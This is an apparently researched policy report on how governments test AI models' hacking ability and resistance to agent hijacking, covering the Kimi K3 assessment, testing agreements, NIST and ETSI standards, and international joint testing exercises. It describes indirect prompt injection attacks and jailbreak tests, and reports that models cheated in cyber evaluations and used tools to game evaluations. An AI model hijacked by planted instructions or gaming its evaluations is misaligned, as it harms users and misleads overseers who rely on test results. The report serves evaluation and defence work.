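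CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) was published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before the weights were due to be released. The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

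The testers also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and, unlike Zero Energy, contains a planted attack route. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

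The ranking looks sound, but the comparison of safeguards is less even. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which is the right way to compare abilities. They then reported that Kimi K3's own safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. They noted that the public versions of the American models have safeguards switched on, but didn't test those safeguards on the same tasks. A reader could easily conclude, without evidence, that the American safeguards work better than Kimi K3's.

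Politics adds to the doubt. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. In his August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared about a month after those reports.

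CAISI has reasons to treat American and Chinese developers differently. It often sees American models before release, when a full report could expose trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses, and companies might stop cooperating if a report embarrassed them. But this means a Chinese developer's failures can appear on a US government website within a week, while an American developer usually gets a chance to fix its failures first. Even if every measurement is correct, a foreign company would be right to see this as unequal treatment.

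UK AISI's participation helps somewhat, because it also publishes critical findings about American models. It hasn't simply flattered American companies in its comparisons either. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

### Who sets the scope?

Critics of voluntary access object that the company being tested decides which model and version the testers get, when, and for how long. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, similarly said of private evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is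 safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change that.

The evidence for this objection is strongest on time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine an Astra model before release. It got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that independent evaluations often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expected this to get worse. CAISI and UK AISI may get better terms than a small non-profit, but the four days of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that UK AISI also works in a hurry.

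Defenders of the agreements reply that testers have no other way to get access to unreleased models, and under current law they are right. NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers. The agreements have also given testers access that a legal right to inspect might not, including to prototype safeguards and to weekly meetings with the engineers who could fix a problem. Companies may be more open with people they choose to invite. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

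This is a good argument for keeping the agreements, but it doesn't show that they are enough. A law could guarantee a minimum testing period and access to the final version, and still leave companies free to cooperate more closely. Some companies already want a larger government role. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems.

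More access wouldn't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings in which evaluators test a model. In July UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To catch such behaviour, testers need to read through what a model did, and a short testing window leaves them little time to do so.

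Governments could make the present system easier to judge without a new law. SecureBio published how many days of testing it had asked for and received, following AEF-1, which also covers conflicts of interest. CAISI and UK AISI could do the same for every evaluation, and also publish which versions they tested and what access the developer refused. This would not reveal weaknesses to attackers, and buyers would know whether a government test lasted four days or four months.

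## Which shared security standards have resulted?

Governments, companies and researchers have produced a vocabulary for attacks on AI and a European standard that lists security measures. Test methods exist mainly as drafts and public code. There appears to be no public minimum level of attack resistance that several organisations have agreed to require.

Little of this came directly from the contests and testing agreements. The European standard, for instance, began as a British code, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted using earlier government guidelines, a public consultation and research it had commissioned. One of the commissioned literature reviews collected 45 recommendations from 67 sources, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Collecting known good practice is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't require anyone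 to attack a model.

### A vocabulary for attacks

NIST issued its taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. It is more closely connected to the testers because staff of the US and British institutes helped write it. The group drew on published research and conversations with experts, and revised the text after public comments.

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, from generative AI, which produces new material such as text. It then groups attacks by the attacker's aim:

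- Availability attacks stop a system from working properly.
- Integrity attacks make it produce wrong results or take wrong actions.
- Privacy attacks extract training data, details of the model or a user's information.
- Misuse attacks, which apply only to generative AI, get around a model's restrictions so that it helps with something harmful.

Attacks through the supply chain, such as tampering with a model before a customer downloads it, have their own heading.

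Each type of attack also has a number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under the first three aims because planted text can disable an agent, misdirect it or make it leak data. Two laboratories that cite this number can be sure they mean the same kind of attack, but their results may still differ because the number doesn't specify which attacks, tasks or scoring to use.

Others have been slow to adopt this vocabulary. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants called for a common taxonomy for AI and cybersecurity specialists in April 2025, a month after NIST published its own. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the slides from a second meeting the following January, still lists the lack of a consistent taxonomy among the complaints NIST had heard. However, these participants wanted terms for managing AI risk across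 a whole organisation, which is more than a classification of attacks can supply.

The European standard makes limited use of NIST's work. It cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy as optional background and has its own glossary, which defines data poisoning but neither backdoors nor indirect prompt injection. It also recommends that organisations consider "membership inference" without explaining the term. (An attacker uses membership inference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.)

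### From a British code to a European standard

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for developing secure AI, which 18 countries endorsed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code with 12 principles and asked for comments between May and August 2024. DSIT had evidence that businesses needed guidance, since 47% of the 350 businesses in a survey of those using or considering AI had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI, and another 13% weren't sure.

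DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then make it the basis of a global standard. But of the 72 organisations that gave a location, 54% were British and only 7%, or about five, came from elsewhere in Europe.

Respondents disagreed about whether the code was detailed enough, with 45% saying yes and 32% saying no. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, kept the level of detail unchanged and commissioned a separate implementation guide. The trade association techUK reported the opposite concern, that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations, not prescriptive requirements. It also pointed out that the government had turned earlier voluntary codes into law when too few companies followed them. Companies therefore had good reason to care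 about the code's wording even though it was not yet enforceable.

The final text, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out in January 2025. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Some of the changes were substantial:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security awareness material for staff | Must review at least every six months | Must review regularly |
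| Red-teaming or other adversarial testing | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Independent testers | Recommended where possible | Recommended |
| Training data from public sources | Must check that it won't compromise security | Must record where it came from and how it is used |
| Hashes (fingerprints) of model files | Recommended as part of the documentation | Must release to those who receive the files |
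| Disposal of old models and data | No principle | New thirteenth principle |

The consultation weakened parts of the draft, but requirements tended to become firmer where a good method already existed. For example, any developer can compute a hash with standard software.

By contrast, DSIT cut back the testing provisions after some respondents called them too prescriptive, noting that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. This is unusually direct evidence that the lack of a shared test method has held back a list of security measures.

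The rule on public training data became less demanding, and probably better. No developer can reliably confirm that a vast collection of web pages is harmless, because a small number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. Developers must instead document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it, under the Code. They should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

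Suppose researchers discover that someone poisoned a particular web page for two days in March. A developer with good records can look up whether it copied the page on either day. An auditor can check that the records exist without detecting a backdoor, which is still very difficult in large models. But the records help only after somebody has found the poison. Recording the web address and time is also only recommended, so a developer could meet the requirement with records too vague to show whether it copied the poisoned page.

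DSIT took the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes how ETSI began turning the specification into a European standard in September, a procedure that includes consultation and a ballot of national standards bodies. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025.

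The text barely changed as the Code became a European standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles as the Code. It divides them into 72 provisions, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave for the April specification. Both the Code and the standard also contain an apparent mistake, defining "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means that they are indirectly affected. One definition in the European text still refers to "the voluntary Code". The national bodies seem to have endorsed a British document more than they negotiated a new one, which may help explain the speed.

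### What the European standard requires

About two-thirds of the 72 provisions contain a requirement, but only two of the six provisions under the testing principle do. Developers must ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and organisations must test AI systems before deploying them. The use of independent testers is a recommendation.

The standard doesn't specify which attacks to try, so a developer could plausibly comply by testing only old, published ones. New attacks can succeed far more often, as they did in CAISI's January 2025 experiment, so two developers could meet the same requirement with tests of very different value.

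Agent hijacking, which has been the main subject of government-backed contests, appears in the introduction as indirect prompt injection but in none of the 72 provisions. However, developers and operators must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, which is highly relevant to hijacking. An assistant that only summarises email would then have no permission to delete files, so someone who hijacked it couldn't make it delete them.

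National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records Slovenia's adoption a week later. The standard has been a success as measured by formal adoption.

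There is much less evidence that companies use the standard. Hall, who works at DSIT, expects companies to cite it in supplier contracts and audits, and describes its requirements as testable. Some are, including the rules on hashes and records. But techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that a companion document on how to assess compliance was still in development in January 2026.

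The legal incentive is also weak. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* gives alignment with the EU's AI Act as a reason for seeking European status for the standard. But EVS lists no directive or regulation for it, so following the standard doesn't appear to give a company a formal way to show that it complies with the Act.

Britain's DSIT promised to update its Code to match ETSI's text, but in May 2026 the Code's official page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no change since January 2025. The delay matters little in practice because the two texts are nearly identical. A bigger obstacle, raised at a workshop on the Code held by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, is that many organisations don't know about security risks specific to AI or lack the technical skill to deal with them.

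### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST started two projects on the same problem. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework, which is voluntary, lists the results that an organisation's security programme should achieve, such as knowing what equipment the organisation has and being able to recover from an attack.

NIST published a concept paper for its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in February 2025 and a preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) that December. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that more than 6,500 people in a "community of interest" contributed. The draft lists nine authors, two from NIST and seven from MITRE, so most of the 6,500 presumably only commented or attended meetings.

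Participants in the April 2025 workshop wanted NIST to build on the Cybersecurity Framework instead of inventing another one, and it did. They also wanted a separate part on data governance, covering the use of sensitive data in AI, but the draft has only the three parts that NIST had originally proposed: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks carried out with AI. NIST referred people interested in data governance to another of its projects.

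Some participants suggested certification, and others said AI tools used in cyber defence needed measurable benchmarks. The profile's format is poorly suited to both because it lists outcomes to achieve. It can include protecting models from tampering, but an organisation still has to decide how to do that and how much protection is enough. After the preliminary draft, NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026 that would link the profile to more outside resources. Its January 2026 road map also included a third workshop, and possibly a second public draft, before the final version.

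The other project responds to workshop participants' requests for more practical guidance. US federal agencies must protect their systems using controls from a large NIST catalogue, such as access limits and activity logs. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems are meant to cover agents, large language models, and AI used for prediction and classification. An overlay for agents could, for instance, explain how to apply the catalogue's general rule about minimum permissions to a program that reads email and makes purchases.

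The overlays may matter more than the profile, because federal agencies already use the catalogue and suppliers want to sell to those agencies. Federal demand helped the Advanced Encryption Standard in the same way, but that standard specified one exact algorithm, and anyone could check whether a product used it correctly. With the overlays, an agency can confirm that an AI agent has a control against hijacking without learning how well the control works.

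### Test methods are still in draft

At the January 2026 workshop, CAISI reported 14 tests of unreleased models (eight from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from xAI) and evaluations of at least 26 models after release. But it was still preparing its guidelines on good evaluation practice.

It had also published two drafts of a guide for developers on managing the misuse of their models, the first in July 2024 and the second in January 2025 after comments from more than 70 experts. A year later, CAISI still described the guide as a draft in its slides. The guide is about people misusing a model, so even a final version wouldn't provide a test for hijacking.

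CAISI had published two technical blog posts on agents. One described the January 2025 hijacking experiment, and the other showed how agents use their tools to cheat on evaluations. Both are useful to testers, but neither commits other organisations to a method. Staff elsewhere in NIST have since issued a draft framework for AI testing in general and a manual based on the ARIA pilot. An international network of government testers also has a best-practice document.

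NIST's public extension of AgentDojo remains the closest thing to a shared method for hijacking tests, but testers still need skilled people to write new attacks.

On 8 January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents, with replies due by 9 March. It asked which threats are unique to agents, where existing cybersecurity methods fall short, how to measure an agent's security, and how to restrict and monitor what an agent can access. CAISI told the January workshop that the replies could inform voluntary guidelines and its own research, so the request was an early step towards a standard. The AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February.

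The consortium that NIST formed in 2024 had grown from just over 200 organisations to more than 290 by January 2026. Its size helps with collecting comments but isn't evidence of agreement. When its "zero draft" on AI testing is ready, a standards committee will still have to negotiate the text.

### No public pass mark

The European standard requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It doesn't specify a maximum success rate for attacks, a number of attempts or a type of attacker. Taken literally, the requirement would have ruled out every model in the 2025 agent contest.

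That can't be the intended meaning, because another provision accepts that some risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. Operators may choose their controls according to cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so each company in effect decides how much security is enough.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 still put much of the groundwork for a common pass mark on their list of things to do. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective of their priorities, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems as the seventh most important. (The US government does have a classified threshold, but it concerns how well a model can hack, not how well it resists attack.)

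A pass mark is harder to agree on than a vocabulary or a list of measures, partly because the choice of measure can decide who passes. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, competitors succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, so it would have passed a standard that allowed success in at most 1% of attempts. But they broke it at least once in 35% of the scenarios, so it would have failed a standard that allowed breaks in at most 10% of scenarios. A company whose agent handles millions of routine messages might care more about the share of attempts that succeed, while a bank worried about a determined thief would care more about the share of scenarios that can be broken.

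Companies also have more to lose from a numerical limit. The lowest attack success rate in the 2025 agent contest was 1.47% of attempts, so every model would have failed a 1% limit. Developers on a standards committee would be unlikely to support a limit that none of their products could meet. They might accept a limit of 10%, but every model in that contest would have met it, so buyers could not have used it to tell which model was safer.

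A single limit for all uses would make little sense. An agent that summarises public news can do far less damage than one that pays bills, even if attackers succeed equally often against both. For much the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues declined to recommend a level of acceptable risk. A committee could set a separate limit for each use, but it would have to repeat the argument for each one.

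The British consultation suggests that this would be hard. The draft's six-month limit for reviewing staff awareness material was easy to meet and check, but DSIT removed it, along with the draft's other fixed time periods, to keep the Code from being too prescriptive. A maximum attack success rate, which is a more demanding requirement, would have had no chance of being included.

### Can a standard keep up with attackers?

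Critics often object that AI security standards committees work more slowly than attackers. Just over two years passed between the guidelines of November 2023 and the European standard based on them, which is quick for a standards body but long enough for developers to replace their models several times. When ETSI adopted the standard, the edition of NIST's taxonomy it cites had been out of date for nearly nine months.

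Revising standards more often would help keep them current, but it would also add to the work of the people who help write them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's account of its workshop, a risk assessment from a year ago may already be outdated, yet participants also complained of consultation fatigue and too many simultaneous standards projects. The small companies and university groups with the least time for meetings would probably drop out first, leaving the largest developers with more influence over the text.

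Supporters of standards can reply that a committee doesn't have to keep up with every attack if it standardizes the test procedure and lets the attacks vary. The European standard contains some rules of this kind, which new attacks don't make obsolete. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. In January 2026, ETSI also published a specification for automated, continuing assessment, on the grounds that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

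This reply is convincing for security measures, because minimum permissions, activity logs and records of training data all help against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It is also right in principle for testing, but the present standards leave too much of the procedure unspecified. A developer who is only required to test can choose weak attacks. A proper procedure would specify the attackers' skill, time and access to the system, and would require them to write new attacks for each round.

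Changing the attacks also makes results harder to compare. An unchanged product could pass in January and fail in June because the attackers had improved. Its developer would find this unfair, although its customers would be at greater risk. Testers could rerun a fixed set of old attacks alongside the new ones to separate changes in the product from changes in the attackers. They could also put an expiry date on each result.

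Gekker and colleagues want red-teaming standards calibrated to particular kinds of adversary. The pass mark could then be an amount of attacker effort instead of a percentage. To pass, an agent might have to withstand two weeks of attacks by five experienced people who know how its defences work. Companies would still argue over the number of weeks, but the standard could keep the same wording as attacks improved, and a buyer could understand the result.

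## Do testers in different countries get the same results?

Teams share a test method only if each can run it and get comparable results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main body studying whether government testers can do this. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed on the new name and a narrower focus on measurement in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network has no power to bind its members or AI companies.

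Members have published results from three joint testing exercises. They ran the exercises mainly to learn about testing methods, so the scores are weak evidence about which models are safe.

### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

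| Institute | School maths, at first | School maths, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

For the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but Singapore's score was still 6.5 points lower, which means its team counted nearly three times as many wrong answers.

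The teams exchanged code and output logs, then read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings, the limit on how much the model could write and the way the scoring software picked out its answer. When a model reasons in writing, the software has to find the final number in a page of text. If it picks the wrong number, or the model hits its limit before reaching the answer, good reasoning can be marked wrong. After the teams aligned their settings, the gap between Singapore and the United States shrank to 0.2 points.

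This is encouraging, but the teams needed each other's code and logs to find the cause. An outsider with only the two original scores might have concluded that the institutes had tested different versions of the model.

The gap of more than nine points on the reading test had a different cause. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the teams made a mistake, but the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help. Readers can't compare the results unless they know which of these each team was measuring.

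### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, all except the United States, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, in slightly different computing environments.

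Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most other languages than in English. An AI judge scored the same answers and disagreed with the humans most often in Japanese, at 18.9%.

A low disagreement rate can still hide a serious problem. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, annotators found 111 unacceptable, and the judge passed 59 of those. Those 59 were about 7% of all the answers but more than half of the unacceptable ones. Typically, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway.

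Human annotators also disagreed. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to help a wrongdoer, but the French annotator didn't. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. The rest, under 20%, probably came from the annotators.

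### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The largest exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. Nine members took part, again without the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

For the fraud and leaks part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They tested two agents, one using a large closed model and the other a smaller open one, with simulated tools such as email. In some tasks, the user asked for something malicious. Others tested hijacking by putting the malicious instruction in a tool's output. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one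 contained a password. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one passed 23%.

Translation affected these scores in ways that had little to do with safety. Some Telugu tools looked for a person's name in Telugu script, but the agents converted the name to English letters, so the tool found no match and the task failed. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

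The results for 13 hijacking tasks involving fraud are especially hard to believe. The larger model passed 31% of them in English, 23% in Japanese, 8% in Mandarin and 100% in Kiswahili. Each language had its own translators and annotators, and Singapore ran each test only once, so translation, annotation or chance could each explain more of the spread than a real difference in the model's behaviour.

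The English tasks allow a cleaner comparison because annotators from several countries checked the same set. Japan's and Australia's figures mostly agree to within a few points. On the 25 harmless but risky requests, however, the smaller model passed 28% (seven tasks) in Japan's table and 12% (three tasks) in Australia's. Australia attributed its low figure mainly to failed tool calls, so the two teams may have classified those failures differently.

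AI judges were even less consistent. On 38 English hijacking tasks, Japanese annotators passed the larger model 25 times, while an AI judge passed it only 10 times. On the 25 risky requests, the same judge passed the smaller model 18 times, while the annotators passed it seven times. A laboratory that relied on this judge would have badly underrated the larger model and overrated the smaller one. Across all the tasks, the two AI judges disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the language, with the highest rates in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

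### The hacking tests

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two open models, which the report calls E and F. They used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones. In each puzzle, the agent must find a hidden piece of text. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and the same tools. Each institute then changed some settings and held the others constant.

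The choice of puzzles mattered most. Model E solved about 67% of InterCode attempts but only about 10% on Cybench. Most other changes made less difference than the testers had expected:

- Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.
- Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered the average scores slightly, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect.
- When the testers removed one of the agents' main tools, the agents usually found a way around the loss, such as running Python through the command line.
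- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E. Its average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's barely changed. (The report's closing advice has the two models the wrong way round.)

Korea had varied the larger model's temperature in the fraud and leaks tasks and found no significant effect. A setting that makes no difference with one model or test can therefore matter a great deal with another, so testers have to check it each time.

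Results also varied by chance. Each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the InterCode puzzles, so two teams that each made a single attempt could easily have got opposite results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that ten attempts were more than enough to estimate an average score.

Some of the puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A stronger model might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what Models E and F could do. Two laboratories that used the same faulty puzzle would get matching but incorrect results.

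The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, as in the public attack contests. Model E stayed ahead of Model F under every prompt the testers tried, although its lead on InterCode ranged from about 6 to 12 points.

### Who ran the tests?

These exercises produced less evidence about reproducibility than you might expect from the number of participants. In the fraud and leaks part, Singapore ran the main tests and sent the outputs to the other institutes to annotate. The hacking results combine three institutes' work without comparing their scores. The 2024 maths and reading tests are still the network's clearest comparison of separate teams running the same test.

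*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines every member's role and finds that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three exercises, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, some involving phishing and impersonation. The records don't show whether the two countries wanted a larger role. But an institute that only annotates can't discover, as the American and Singaporean teams did in 2024, that the lead's software is misreading answers. The same study found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

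### What the members agreed on

The network has since focused more on written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting, including that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list in the United States.

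Members and industry representatives left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- which details they should keep secret
- how flexible a reporting template should be
- how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer document, *Best Practice* (2026), around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. Much of its advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. The guide recommends that evaluators start with a small trial run, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large gap. They should also check AI judges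 against human verdicts, repeat each question several times, and keep complete logs. To avoid tuning prompts to the questions used for the final score, they should adjust the prompts on a separate part of the data.

The guide still doesn't settle which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes members' separate papers on some of the open questions. France's paper recommends starting with cheap tests that could change a decision. Canada's favours being open about methods but keeping dangerous data and jailbreak details secret.

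### Does agreement amount to a standard?

Getting ten members to endorse one text is an achievement, and the guide gives evaluators a common way to work. But it is not a shared test method, because each evaluator still chooses the questions, prompts and number of attempts. Two institutes could follow it carefully and still report reading scores nine points apart, though their records would show why.

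The gap is wider for AI security because the guide excludes red-teaming and doesn't cover the special problems of testing agents. A laboratory that wants to measure hijacking will find useful advice on logs and statistics, but nothing about how skilled the attackers should be or how much time they should have. Members plan to work on agents next.

The drafting process was also narrower than a standards committee's. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, and companies had helped raise the open questions in San Diego. UK AISI's accounts of the two meetings describe discussions with these groups but mention no public draft or procedure for settling their objections. The guide describes its contents as the work of network members.

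No major developer or outside evaluator appears to have publicly committed to following the network's guide, although it is only a few months old. The AEF-1 standard, by contrast, already has several adopters. Developers have a stronger reason to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guide imposes no such requirement, but it could help developers meet the Code's.

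China is not a member of the network and took no part in the three exercises. Several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but there is no published exercise in which it and the network's members ran the same tests. Australia handled the Mandarin part of the agent exercise, and Canada handled Cantonese in the earlier one. Their staff could judge the language, but a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept a method that no Chinese institution helped to test.

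The American role has become less certain since CAISI moved away from publishing its findings, even though it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Other members still depend on American work. The hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench even though the United States didn't take part, and the network's guide is based on NIST's draft. Members can keep using what is already public, but the teams had to see one another's results, code and logs to explain the gap in the maths scores. If CAISI continues to share such material privately, the institutes can still correct one another's mistakes, but outsiders won't be able to check whether the results agree.

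## What changes when security agencies become the host?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which AI models count as dangerously good at hacking. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had tested models' hacking ability since 2024, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

### What the order says

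*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials, a list that does not include NIST.

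"Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) and *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) both take it to include judging each model. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order doesn't guarantee that a company will see its own model's score.

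The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, not when the public does. For example, a developer giving a model to a group of banks on 1 March could give officials access on 30 January and release the model publicly in the summer. The developer could also wait until 27 February to give officials access, because 30 days is a maximum. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

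The order also says that this section does not authorize a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models. This limit is real but applies only to this section, and the government has other ways to pressure a developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that has seen this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

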